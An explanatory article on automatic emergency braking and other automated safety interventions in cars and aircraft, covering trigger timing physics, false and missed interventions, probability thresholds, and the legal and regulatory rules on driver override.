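# Automated safety intervention and human control in vehicles and other safety-critical machines

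## Protective layers and the choice they force

Automated safety intervention is the use of software to prevent an accident by acting on a machine's controls while a person is operating it. The most familiar form is automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies a car's brakes when it predicts a collision. Carmakers now fit AEB to nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) sold in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) by IIHS, a road-safety research body funded by insurers. Aircraft, trains and medical devices carry comparable systems. In all these systems, the software's action can conflict with the operator's, and designers have to decide beforehand what the machine will do when that happens.

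Suppose a driver comes up behind a car that has slowed to turn off the road. The driver has seen it, has checked that the next lane is free and is about to steer round it when the driver's own car brakes hard. Its software had measured a short and shrinking gap and had not yet detected any sign that the driver planned to steer. The driver is now losing speed with traffic behind, at the start of a manoeuvre that needed the speed. Lexus warns NX300 owners in the manual that the system may operate when there is no possibility of a collision, for instance when the driver changes lanes to overtake or passes a vehicle that is turning.

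VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11501624* reproduces a Michigan driver's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The driver was crossing an intersection at 55 mph, passing a vehicle waiting in the turn lane, when the Subaru braked by itself and skidded. The vehicle behind nearly hit it. The driver pressed the accelerator to get clear and switched off the automatic braking immediately afterwards. If the waiting vehicle had been in the driver's lane and the driver had been looking at a phone, the same braking might have prevented a serious crash.

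### The layer and its chain

A car with AEB is a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software controls a physical motion or process through sensors and actuators (parts, such as brake pumps and steering motors, that turn signals into force). NIST's *cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, includes human components in such a system. This fits a car, since the driver supplies many of its inputs.

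A protective layer is a subsystem that monitors a machine and acts to prevent harm, rather than doing the machine's normal task. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is an example, though on most journeys it does not intervene. Cruise control does not qualify because holding a speed is part of ordinary driving. Atkins (2009), in *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks*, describes what a layer that can overrule its operator must do, using aircraft as the main case. It must continually monitor the vehicle's state, predict near-term risk, compute a way to reduce that risk, and warn the operator if there is time.

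In AEB this work runs as a chain of five steps, which the software repeats many times a second.

1. Sense. A forward camera, a radar or both observe the road. The camera is good at telling a pedestrian from a van, the radar at measuring distance and closing speed.
2. Track. Software matches the camera's detections with the radar's and follows each object from one moment to the next, so that a stray echo does not count as a car. In MathWorks' *Autonomous Emergency Braking with Sensor Fusion*, a simulation model for engineers, this is a module of its own, separate from the one that decides on braking.
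3. Predict. The software projects the car's path and the object's motion forward. The usual measure is time to collision (TTC), the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, or the seconds left if nothing changes.
4. Decide. The software compares the prediction with its thresholds, checks what the driver is doing with the pedals and the wheel, and selects a response.
5. Brake. The actuators build up pressure, which itself takes time.

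Errors can enter at any step, and prediction is a common source. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA's final AEB rule, discusses an example Honda gave during the rulemaking. The road bends left, and a car is parked on the right, beyond the bend. The sensors correctly detect the parked car and its distance, but the system assumes the vehicle will continue straight and wrongly places the parked car in its path. NHTSA answered that software can work out the shape of the road and that the data improve as the vehicle gets closer. Both points are fair, but waiting for better data leaves less time for braking to help.

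This chain registers the driver's intention only once the driver moves a pedal or the wheel, which is why the car in the opening case braked. Some researchers try to predict what the driver is about to do. *CARPAL* (2020) describes a system that scores the driver's probable path against its own planner's path. It takes over only when it has high confidence that the driver's path is bad and the planner's is good. It warns the driver in milder cases, and most of the time it neither warns nor intervenes.

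### The ladder of interventions

A protective layer can stay silent, warn the driver or intervene with varying degrees of authority. At the lowest level of action, it warns with a sound or a red symbol and leaves the rest to the driver. At the next level, it adds braking force when the driver has pressed the pedal too gently. A stronger system acts without any input from the driver but lets the driver override it. The strongest acts and overrides the driver's commands.

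The terms for these levels of intervention are not always used consistently. In its report on rear-end crashes, NTSB, the US accident investigator, treats collision warning, dynamic brake support (the added force) and autonomous emergency braking as separate systems, while NHTSA, the regulator, uses "AEB" for all three together. Drivers also confuse the levels. In a Consumer Reports survey that NHTSA cites, owners complained that the word "BRAKE" lit up on the dashboard and the car then failed to stop. They had thought the warning meant the car would brake itself, when it was telling them to brake.

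*Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (2019) expresses the difference between advice and action in a simple equation. Let *h* be the acceleration the driver commands and *m* the machine's contribution. With advice alone, the car receives *h*, and the machine can influence the result only by changing the driver's mind. With active control, the car receives *h* + *m*, where the designers keep *m* small. The equation could be extended to the top rung, where *h* drops out and the car receives *m*.

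Four systems that most drivers already own sit at different heights:

| System | What it does by itself | What the driver can do at that moment | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-lock brakes | Release and reapply brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock | Nothing; a harder push does not lock the wheel | Acts and refuses |
| Stability control | Brakes single wheels and cuts engine power when the car starts to slide | Very little, though some cars have a switch for turning it off beforehand | Acts and refuses |
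| Lane keeping | Steers the car back towards its lane | Hold the wheel against it, or use the indicator | Acts unless refused |
| AEB | Warns, adds to the driver's braking, or brakes unaided | Depends on the make | Anywhere from warning to refusal |

Anti-lock brakes sit at the top of the ladder of intervention, but hardly anyone minds them. A driver who stamps on the pedal wants to stop and still be able to steer, and the system overrides only the part of the command that would prevent this. *Governance & Autonomy* (2020) analyses how much power assistance systems should hold over a driver who is overtaking. Its options range from full autonomy with no help to a strict version that can cut the acceleration, block the lane change and, if the driver has already pulled out, return the car to its place behind the slower vehicle, thwarting the driver's whole aim. A system's height on the ladder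 is therefore a poor guide to how much drivers will resent it, and the gap between what the driver wants and what the car does is probably a better one.

The term "emergency steering" covers functions that leave the driver with different amounts of control. Kia's *Emergency Steering (Driver steering assist)* describes one that adds steering effort once the driver has begun to swerve. Kia's *Emergency Steering* describes another that responds to a vehicle approaching from the side and cancels if the driver turns the wheel quickly or brakes. Transport Canada's *Automatic emergency steering* likewise says that drivers can take over by turning the wheel. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) notes that some proposed systems disconnect the steering wheel from the steering rack during the avoidance manoeuvre, so that turning it has no effect.

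### Right and wrong, acting and silent

At any instant, harm is either imminent or not, and the protective layer either acts or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. In a right intervention, the layer acts when harm is imminent. In a false intervention, which engineers also call a false positive and drivers call phantom braking, it acts when harm is not imminent. In a missed intervention, it does not act when harm is imminent. In right silence, it does not act when no harm is imminent, which is the case for nearly all driving time and generates no reports.

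A writer for Autocar describes a false intervention in which an SUV stopped itself abruptly in the middle of its lane on a clear road. The main danger in such cases is being hit from behind. NHTSA named rear impact as the particular risk when it opened an investigation into the 2018–2019 Volkswagen Atlas, after 59 complaints of braking with no apparent obstruction ahead. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) describes missed interventions in track tests of four cars at intersections by the American motoring association AAA. The cars' AEB prevented collisions in the standardised scenarios, but three of the four crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

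Sorting real events into these categories is harder than defining them, because a successful intervention prevents the collision that would have shown it was needed. In *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations*, Gong and Wang search recorded bus data for braking events and classify each one by the collision risk at the time and the driver's response. Both criteria are sensible but can mislead. A driver who does not brake may have seen that the road was clear, or may not have been looking. In the opening case, a short TTC would suggest that the intervention was correct, while the driver would insist that it was false.

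Regulators avoid the difficulty by setting a physical limit in a staged test. Under the US rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, automatic braking in the false-activation tests must not produce a peak deceleration that exceeds that of manual braking alone by 0.25 g (about 9 km/h per second) or more. One test uses a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches. Brief, light braking over the plate would pass, so the rule prohibits only false activations that brake fairly hard.

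### Who holds authority

Authority is the power to have one's command carried out when human and machine disagree. In an override, one party cancels the other's command, so the term is ambiguous unless the writer says which party did it. The Subaru driver overrode the car with the accelerator. *Design of Safer Control for Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen and Shin, 2026) uses the same verb for the opposite case, in which AEB overrides the driver when it detects an object ahead.

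A soft limit resists the operator but yields to enough force or a deliberate act, while a hard limit does not yield. Which kind a driver faces can depend on the maximum torque the machine applies to the steering wheel. *Model-based Evaluation of Driver Control Workloads in Haptic-based Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) simulates a driver and an automated system that both turn the wheel during an overtaking manoeuvre. In one kind of conflict, only one of them steers to overtake, for example because the system has detected a vehicle in the driver's blind spot. In another, both steer to overtake but follow different lines. The simulation caps the machine's torque at 5 newton-metres so that the driver can always overpower it. On a wheel 38 cm across, that is a pull of about 26 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of 2.7 kg. The simulator that Bhardwaj and colleagues built has a wheel of that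 size, and its motor can deliver up to 66 newton-metres, or nearly 350 newtons at the rim. Without the cap, a soft limit on that wheel could become a hard one for many drivers.

Both of these set-ups allow shared control, in which human and machine act on the same control at once. In traded control, only one acts at a time, as when tapping the brake disengages cruise control. On the road, the boundary between shared and traded control is less clear. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examined driver takeovers from driver-assistance systems. In 65.6% of the takeovers with a recorded brake or steering action, the driver began to act while the system was still engaged. The overlap was usually short, with a median of 0.08 seconds.

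### When the layer may start, and who wins once it has

Arguments about AEB often confuse when the system may start to act with who has the final say if the driver then wants something else. One example is the dispute over the US rule. NHTSA decided that a car must not touch the vehicle in front in its tests, which go up to 80 km/h with no help from the driver. Carmakers objected that their systems would have to brake earlier, while the driver could still steer clear, and that this would take authority from the driver. The agency rejected the objection, arguing that steering clear requires a free adjacent lane and a driver able to handle the car at that speed, and that it would expect a driver to brake first anyway. It added that the rule does not specify what AEB must do when the driver steers to avoid a crash.

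That last remark is a bigger concession than anything else in the reply. The rule pushes carmakers to start braking early but doesn't settle whether the driver or the car has the final say. A car that brakes early and releases the brakes when the driver turns the wheel could comply, and so could a car that keeps braking regardless. The carmakers' complaint about authority applies mainly to the car that keeps braking. It also applies somewhat to the other, because tyres have limited grip and a car that is already braking hard has less left for turning. The timing of braking is now under review. In a press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposes moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031 and asks for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

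Designers can choose any combination of when a system intervenes and how easily the human can override it. Lane keeping intervenes early, when the car has only drifted, and is easy to override. Brussels Signal (2026) reports that, according to carmakers, using the indicator or giving active driver input is typically enough. Atkins proposes nearly the reverse, with the human keeping ultimate authority until the risk is grave and the automation then overriding the human just in time, strictly to restore a safe state.

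Aviation accidents show the risks of giving priority to either the software or the pilots. Chen and Shin note that the original flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX had priority over the pilots and relied on a single sensor, and that two aircraft crashed after the sensor's readings went wrong. Boeing's revision checks two sensors and returns priority to the pilots. This protects against a faulty machine, but not against a pilot who crashes deliberately, as happened on Germanwings flight 9525.

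Engineers and regulators have proposed four ways to resolve conflicts between the driver and the machine. In the first, the machine may warn and even act, but a deliberate input from the driver cancels its action. In the second, the machine overrides the driver, but only in grave danger and only until the vehicle is safe again. In the third, both act together, with the machine correcting the driver's command instead of replacing it. Chen and Shin argue for the fourth, run-time arbitration, in which software chooses whose command to follow in each case, based on current evidence about which is safe to carry out.

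## When a machine must act, and how sure it must be

In all four arrangements, the software needs a trigger, the point at which it brakes without waiting for the driver. Physics sets the latest moment at which braking can still prevent a crash. How early the car can sensibly act depends on how well it can predict what the driver and everyone else will do.

### The last moment to brake and the last moment to steer

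Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*. If it brakes with a constant deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Dividing that distance by the speed gives the last TTC at which braking can prevent contact:

TTC (brake) = *v*/(2*a*)

Twice the speed means braking twice as early. Steering follows a different rule. To clear the obstacle, the car must move sideways by a distance *w*, and with a constant sideways acceleration *a*ᵧ it covers *w* = ½*a*ᵧ*t*² in time *t*. Solving for the time gives:

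TTC (steer) = √(2*w*/*a*ᵧ)

Speed has dropped out. A faster car uses up more road during the swerve, but the swerve takes just as long.

A car travelling at 80 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² must start braking 1.39 s before it would reach an obstacle, about 31 m away, to avoid hitting it. If the driver can avoid the obstacle by moving 2 m sideways at 6 m/s², steering can start as late as 0.82 s before, about 18 m away. The two times are equal near 47 km/h. Below that speed, the system can wait until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle and still stop the car in time. Above it, a system that must avoid all contact has to brake while a driver could still steer clear.

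The table repeats the calculation for other speeds. The last column gives the speed of impact if the car brakes only when the driver can no longer steer clear.

| Speed | Braking must begin at | Steering can wait until | Impact speed if braking waits for the steering limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.52 s | 0.82 s | No impact |
| 50 km/h | 0.87 s | 0.82 s | 12 km/h |
| 80 km/h | 1.39 s | 0.82 s | 51 km/h |
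| 100 km/h | 1.74 s | 0.82 s | 73 km/h |

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas assume that brakes and tyres deliver their full force at once. Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, simulated a compact car with a short brake delay and a deceleration that takes 0.4 s to build up to 10 m/s². From 60 km/h, the car had to start braking at a time to collision of 1.09 s, where the simple formula gives 0.83 s. The gap was larger for steering. The car had to start its swerve at 1.01 s, against roughly 0.6 s by the formula, because sideways force also takes time to build and the car cannot hold the peak throughout a controlled lane change. With both delays included, the crossover for a stationary car ahead is between 50 and 60 km/h. If the car ahead is moving slowly, closing speed replaces *v* and the crossover rises to nearly 80 km/h.

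Both limits come earlier on a wet road. Halving the grip doubles the braking time but multiplies the steering time by only √2. In the 80 km/h example, braking would have to begin 2.78 s before impact and steering 1.15 s before, and the crossover would drop to 33 km/h. Khayyat, Arrigoni and Cheli (2021), in *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System*, simulated a car that received the road's grip in advance. It began braking 44 m before the predicted collision point on a slippery surface, compared with 34 m on a normal one. Most cars have no such information. *An Open Simulation Approach to Identify Chances and Limitations* (2013), which describes a model from the German road research institute BASt, notes that a car can estimate grip only under its own tyres, not on the road ahead. It suggests using the windscreen wipers as a rough clue.

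The steering limit also depends on the driver's skill. The BASt model uses both 1 g of sideways acceleration, which dry tyres allow but ordinary drivers seldom use, and 0.6 g. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (2023) instead calculates when a driver must brake or steer to avoid the crash comfortably. For a 2 m move, the limit is 0.64 s at 1 g, 0.82 s at 0.6 g and 1.15 s for a gentler swerve at 3 m/s². Automatic braking at 1.15 s would therefore help a cautious driver who could no longer avoid the crash, but it would interrupt a skilled driver who still had time to swerve harder.

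### Where regulators and carmakers set the trigger

The cautious convention is to brake automatically only once the driver can no longer avoid the crash. The BASt model adopts it because the Vienna Convention on road traffic requires drivers to remain in command of their vehicles, and because carmakers fear liability if a false intervention causes a crash with the traffic behind. Seiniger (2021), in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, estimates that drivers can still steer clear until about 1 s before impact in cars and 2 s in trucks, and argues that regulators can require braking only after that point. A car that starts braking 1 s before it would hit an obstacle, at 8 m/s², can stop in time from at most 58 km/h, even ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force.

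The UN rules for cars fit within that limit. Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026) explain in *Will it stop?* that the rules require cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h and to reduce the speed of impact at up to 60 km/h. In March 2026 they drove two recent cars at a dummy vehicle on a Dutch test track. Automatic emergency braking came on late and abruptly, typically about 1 s after a warning. It stopped the cars every time below 40 km/h but less consistently at higher speeds. The test driver had to swerve in four of 20 runs at up to 70 km/h, and four cases are too few to establish whether speed was the cause.

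On the same two cars, adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, stopped almost every time, with some failures at 80 km/h and above. It often began braking gently well before AEB would have acted. The cars could detect the obstacle and stop for it, so AEB's late braking looks like a deliberate choice. Drivers who turn on cruise control have asked the car to manage the gap, but AEB acts without that request and appears to hold back when the driver shows signs of activity. The test drivers steered as little as possible because the cars might treat steering as a sign of engagement and suppress braking. Approach speeds also varied much more in failed runs, and the software may have treated those changes as deliberate driver inputs.

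The US rule goes beyond the cautious convention, since it tests whether a car can avoid contact without the driver's help at up to 80 km/h. When NHTSA (2024) rejected most of the carmakers' petitions against the rule, it maintained that the rule does not dictate when braking starts. That is formally true, but to pass the 80 km/h test with a stationary vehicle, a car must start braking at least about 1.4 s before the projected impact. With the stronger brakes and the build-up time that Esquer and colleagues assumed, the figure is 1.37 s, well before Seiniger's 1 s.

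Carmakers also need a margin for variation in when braking begins. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, pointed to NHTSA's tests of three cars at lower speeds, where the TTC at which braking began varied by at least 0.15 s. In the example at 80 km/h, braking 0.15 s late means hitting the obstacle at 26 km/h. The Alliance and others asked to be allowed several attempts at each test, such as five passes out of seven. NHTSA refused, saying that controlling the variation was the manufacturers' job. A manufacturer that must pass every run has good reason to set the trigger earlier still.

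Braking in stages can soften the conflict. In one scheme that Khayyat and colleagues describe, a slow car brakes fully at the last moment when braking could still avoid a crash. A fast car brakes lightly at that point, and fully only after steering can no longer avoid the crash. Another scheme requests a deceleration of 3 m/s² from a time to collision of 2 s, 6 m/s² from 1.6 s and 10 m/s² from 0.7 s. Light braking does less harm if the prediction is wrong and leaves the tyres more grip for a swerve. At high speed, the first scheme will not avoid every crash, and its designers classify that case as mitigation.

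Regulators are still revising when automatic emergency braking must start. UN specifications adopted in 2022 require it to start earlier in trucks, according to the German transport ministry, BMDV. A UN working group plans to examine speed-reduction requirements and false interventions together, with a draft regulation due in January 2028, according to UNECE's *AEBS2 informal group status report to GRVA*.

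### Predicting people

Earlier braking looks better in any study that contains only crashes. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches to an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuver* (2021) summarises a 2019 study by Haus, Sherony and Gabler that replayed US pedestrian crashes with theoretical AEB systems. Earlier triggers and shorter delays prevented more of the crashes, whether the braking was early and weak or late and hard. But every case in the data had ended in a crash, so an early trigger could never be false. In ordinary traffic it can be, according to Jones in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, either because a sensor reports a hazard that does not exist or because the situation changes and a real hazard goes away.

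Better sensors would fix only the first problem. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) ran a simple AEB program on drone recordings of real traffic, which gave it the position and speed of every road user in its field of view. The program projected their current motion forward, braking partially at a TTC of 1.6 s and fully at 0.6 s. In 168 of the 204 interventions classified after cases with suspect data were removed, the predicted collision would not have happened even if the driver had never braked. Most of the triggers came at intersections and roundabouts, where people turn and give way, and none came in almost 36,000 km of driving on the main highway recordings. The proportion can't be applied to cars on sale, because the program was deliberately simple and doubtful cases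 were counted as false, but it does show that a system can predict badly even with nearly perfect sensing.

Pedestrians are especially hard to predict because they can stop almost at once. In the BASt model, someone walking at 5 km/h can stop comfortably within 60 cm. Until about 0.4 s before they would reach the car's path, a pedestrian who will stop at the kerb may be moving exactly like one who won't. A system that braked for both would make many false interventions, and drivers might turn it off. Esquer and colleagues therefore let their simulated system act only when the pedestrian was within 1 m of the vehicle's path.

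The car also has to predict what its own driver will do. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System*, measured when drivers began to brake in 75 dangerous episodes behind another vehicle. Their fitted curves imply that at 36 km/h, half the drivers had braked by a time to collision (TTC) of 2.2 s and 95% by about 1 s. In the simple calculation, the last moment to brake at that speed is at a TTC of 0.63 s. A car could therefore wait until nearly all these drivers had reacted and treat a driver who still hadn't braked as inattentive. But the recorders saved only episodes with braking of at least 0.4 g, so the data omit drivers who steered round the vehicle ahead without braking hard, and the rule would wrongly classify them as inattentive.

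### The probability at which to act

Since the car cannot be certain, it has to act on a probability. Let *p* be the probability of a crash if the car does not brake, *L*_false the loss from a false intervention and *L*_missed the loss from a missed one. Braking carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*_false, and holding back carries *p* × *L*_missed. Braking is the better choice when:

*p* > *L*_false / (*L*_false + *L*_missed)

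Elkan (2001) derives the general form of this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The rule can favour acting on the less likely possibility, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. If a missed intervention is 50 times as harmful as a false one, the machine should intervene when the probability that intervention is needed exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This threshold rises to 9% if a missed intervention is 10 times as harmful, and to 50% if the two errors are equally harmful. A truck close behind raises the threshold because it makes a false intervention more dangerous. A higher speed towards a stationary car lowers it because it makes a missed intervention worse.

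Elkan warns that all losses must be measured from the same baseline. Even a correct intervention can throw passengers forward or cause a rear-end crash, so *L*_missed should be the loss from the crash minus the loss from the hard stop that would have prevented it. The rule also assumes that the machine cannot postpone its decision. A car that estimates a 2% crash risk at a TTC of 3 s, with more than a second left before it must brake, loses nothing by waiting for better evidence. The threshold matters once further delay would make a crash unavoidable or more severe.

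Engineers also disagree about what makes an intervention necessary. Betschinske and Peters find three definitions in the literature: the driver would have wanted it, the situation was dangerous by some measure, or a collision would otherwise have occurred. The formula above uses the third. When three people with automotive engineering backgrounds judged the 204 simulated interventions, all three gave the same rating for only 73% of them, so the data for estimating *p* depend partly on opinion.

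### Why a good system can be wrong most of the time

Emergencies are rare, which makes *p* easy to overestimate. In an invented example, engineers train software on recordings, half of which show emergencies, and it correctly learns to assign a certain pattern a 99% probability of being an emergency. If only one in 1,000 comparable situations on the road is an emergency, the probability for the same pattern is about 9%. Elkan gives the general correction for when the base rate, the proportion of cases that are real emergencies, changes.

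The rarity of emergencies also affects how well a finished system appears to perform. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a fleet of cars meets 10 real emergencies over 10 million km. Its AEB acts correctly in 9.5 of them on average, but also makes 20 false interventions. It catches 95% of emergencies, yet only 32% of its 29.5 interventions are right. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) likewise argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that because collisions are so rare, even a sensitive warning system with a low false-alarm rate gives mostly false alarms.

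A carmaker could accurately report one false intervention per 500,000 km, while a critic could accurately report that two out of three of the same system's interventions are false. The carmaker is dividing by distance, nearly all of it uneventful, and the critic by the number of interventions. At the carmaker's rate, someone who drives 15,000 km a year would expect one false intervention every 33 years, but a million such drivers would have 30,000 a year between them, enough to bring a regulator many complaints. The critic's figure also depends on how dangerous the roads are. If emergencies became half as common and the system made just as many false interventions, the share of correct ones would fall from a third to about a fifth with no change in the software.

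Neither figure alone shows whether the system is worth having. At the 1:50 ratio, its 9.5 right interventions avoid 475 units of loss and its 20 false ones cause 20. It would break even at 475 false interventions per 10 million km, when only about 2% of its interventions would be right. This assumes drivers leave the system on. Any who switch it off because of false interventions lose its protection in real emergencies.

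## The view that the driver must keep the last word

Some automatic interventions will be wrong however carefully a carmaker sets the trigger, so someone has to be able to stop them. Under the UN rules for cars, the driver can cancel an intervention with a deliberate input.

### Billings and the pilot in command

The view took shape in aviation. In 1976, Edwards identified six design problems in aircraft automation, the first of which was unclear thinking about the partnership between person and machine, according to MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021). Billings, a former flight surgeon at NASA, proposed an answer in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991), which starts from the pilot's legal position. The pilot in command bears the ultimate responsibility for safety, and US regulations grant the pilot nearly unlimited authority to meet it. The other principles follow from that. A pilot can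 command a flight only by being involved in it, and can be involved only with enough information. The pilot must also be able to monitor the automation, which has to behave predictably so that people can notice when it fails. Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilot, since people fail too.

One argument for giving the driver the last word is that people notice and understand things that sensors miss. Billings writes that people can pick out a signal in noise, reason under uncertainty and think in abstractions, which lets them cope with failures no designer foresaw. In 1989, for example, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and the aircraft lost its hydraulic controls. The crew steered it to Sioux City using the thrust of the remaining engines. Computers have changed greatly since Billings wrote in 1991, but braking software is still limited to the information from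 its sensors and its model of traffic. Most of the unnecessary triggers that Betschinske and Peters found occurred at intersections and roundabouts, where a driver can often tell that the other car is about to give way. A driver caught on a level crossing may need to push through the lowered barrier, which a radar detects as an obstacle like any other.

The argument from responsibility is about fairness. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former assistant to Billings, recounts it in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, an article in a magazine for air traffic controllers. Planners wanted aircraft to choose their own routes. They accepted that controllers could not spot every conflict between these routes and would have to rely on automation. According to Dekker, Billings replied that the controllers would still get the blame, and that nobody can be responsible for something without full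 authority over it. This supports giving the driver the last word only as long as the law holds the driver responsible. A country could also satisfy the principle by making the carmaker responsible instead.

Another argument for this view is that the machine may be faulty. Some older propeller aircraft had a device that sensed a loss of thrust after take-off and turned the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind to cut drag. Once the crew had armed it, it acted without them. It helped when it worked, but Billings reports several accidents after such devices shut down healthy engines. Billings also criticises electronic engine controllers that cut an overspeeding engine to idle without checking whether any other engine was still running. Pilots could not lock these controllers out, and Billings calls such automation "insubordinate".

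Hard limits cause a related problem even when nothing is broken. Billings cites a pilot who had to bank a wide-body airliner abruptly to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and others who exceeded the permitted loads and nearly always recovered the aircraft, though with damage. Such cases show that pilots sometimes need to exceed normal limits, but not how often they do so by mistake.

The comparison with cars is weakest on training and involvement. An airline pilot trains for emergencies and usually has a colleague watching. AEB is most useful to a driver who is looking at a phone, and who therefore fails Billings's first condition for command. That driver is also unlikely to override the system, so the right to override does harm only when the driver looks up, panics and does the wrong thing.

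### The Vienna Convention and the UN rules

Road law reached a similar position. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries but not the United States, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 8(5) adds that the driver must "at all times be able to control" the vehicle. This wording seemed to forbid a car from acting in the driver's place, although the drafters did not have computer-controlled braking in mind. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, records a proposal to remove that conflict.

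The resulting paragraph, Article 8(5bis), has applied since 2016. It requires a system that influences driving either to meet the international technical regulations for vehicles or to let the driver override it or switch it off. The Convention therefore guarantees an override only where a system falls outside the technical regulations, though people often cite it as if the guarantee covered every car. For a system within the regulations, the driver's rights depend on those regulations.

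A later amendment covers self-driving cars. The UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) sets out Article 34 bis, under which an automated driving system can satisfy the requirement for a driver while it is in use. The system must comply with domestic technical rules and domestic law on its operation, and the article has effect only in countries that have such rules. The United Nations Treaty Collection dates the amendment's acceptance to January 2022. The amendment does not change Article 8(5bis), so the position of a driver with AEB remains the same.

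For AEB, the technical regulation is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), since revised. Its introduction states that the driver can take control at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or an accelerator kick-down (pressing the pedal to the end of its travel). The binding clause requires a way for the driver to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Any "positive action" that shows the driver is aware of the emergency, such as kick-down or using the indicator, may trigger the interruption. The carmaker must give the body that tests the car a list of the actions that work in its car.

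The clause sets no pedal travel, force or duration. Two cars can comply even if one stops braking at a firm press and the other only when the pedal reaches the floor. A driver who changes cars may not know which kind they are driving, and few drivers will see the list.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) applies the same principle to systems that steer and control speed continuously while the driver supervises. The driver remains responsible and must have a safe way to override or switch off the system at any time. The driver may override it with the brake, accelerator, steering or transmission.

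### How a car recognises an override

A car has to infer a driver's decision from movements and forces. Sensors measure the accelerator pedal's position, and the software calculates the pedal's speed from successive readings. Pressing the pedal cannot by itself count as refusing the intervention, because a driver who has not seen the stopped car ahead is probably still pressing it. The software therefore has to check whether the driver pressed the pedal further after the warning or braking began. In the steering column, one sensor measures the torque the driver applies and another measures the wheel's angle. The brake pedal's travel or the hydraulic pressure shows how hard the driver is braking. The software compares these readings with thresholds and may require an input to last for a set time, so that it does not mistake a jolt from a pothole for a deliberate input.

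Each threshold brings back the choice between false and missed interventions, this time about the driver's input.

| Input | If a small input is enough | If only a large input is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator position and rate | The braking throws the driver forward, the foot presses the pedal and the car stops braking | A driver who needs to get off a level crossing must floor the pedal before the car will move |
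| Steering torque and angle | A startled jerk at the wheel cancels braking that was needed | A driver who steers smoothly round the obstacle is still braking hard, with less grip left for the turn |
| Brake force | A light dab counts as the driver taking charge, and the car brakes too little | A driver slowing gently on purpose gets a full emergency stop |
| Time the input must last | A brief jolt counts as a decision | The car goes on braking while the driver waits |

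For the last row, at a deceleration of 8 m/s², every extra 0.3 s of waiting takes another 9 km/h off the car's speed. Cellina and colleagues' test drivers steered as little as they could because some carmakers may set the steering threshold low.

Steering is the only control with an official limit on the force a driver needs to override the system. A 2016 UN draft would have required "excessive" steering intervention to be suppressed so that the driver could still steer, but it didn't define "excessive". OICA, the international carmakers' association, called for objective thresholds instead in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions* (2016). *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) sets such a threshold. The driver must be able to override an emergency steering function or an automated lane change with no more than 50 newtons at the wheel, about the weight of 5 kg. On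 a wheel 38 cm across, that force produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres, nearly twice the cap in the overtaking simulation described earlier.

Testers measure on a track how much force a driver needs to override the steering system. In the procedure that Law Insider's *Overriding force test Sample Clauses* reproduces, the car first follows a curved lane while the driver applies no force to the wheel. The driver then steers against the system, and the force must not exceed 50 newtons. An amendment proposed for 2020 would let testers measure the force with the car's own sensor or an outside device such as a steering robot, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

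OICA reports that everyone who tried the 50-newton force on a test bench in 2017 agreed that it was easy to handle. This is decent evidence that drivers are strong enough to override the steering, but weaker evidence that a driver could do it with one hand on the wheel and no idea why the car is turning. The limit also sets only a maximum force, so a car whose automatic steering could be overridden by the lightest touch would pass.

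### What a threshold can cost

In the invented fleet described earlier, AEB makes 9.5 right interventions and 20 false ones over 10 million km. If drivers press the accelerator on purpose in half of the false interventions and by mistake in a tenth of the right ones, cars with a low threshold give way about 11 times, and the driver is right in 10 of them. But if a missed intervention is 50 times as harmful as a false one, the 10 good overrides prevent at most 10 units of loss, while the roughly one mistaken override adds about 48.

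Suppose the threshold is raised to a kick-down that the driver must hold for a moment, and that this lets through six of the 10 good overrides and only a tenth of the mistaken ones. Four drivers with a good reason to override would then fail to do so. The overrides that succeed would save up to 6 units and lose just under 5, so the driver's last word would be barely worth having.

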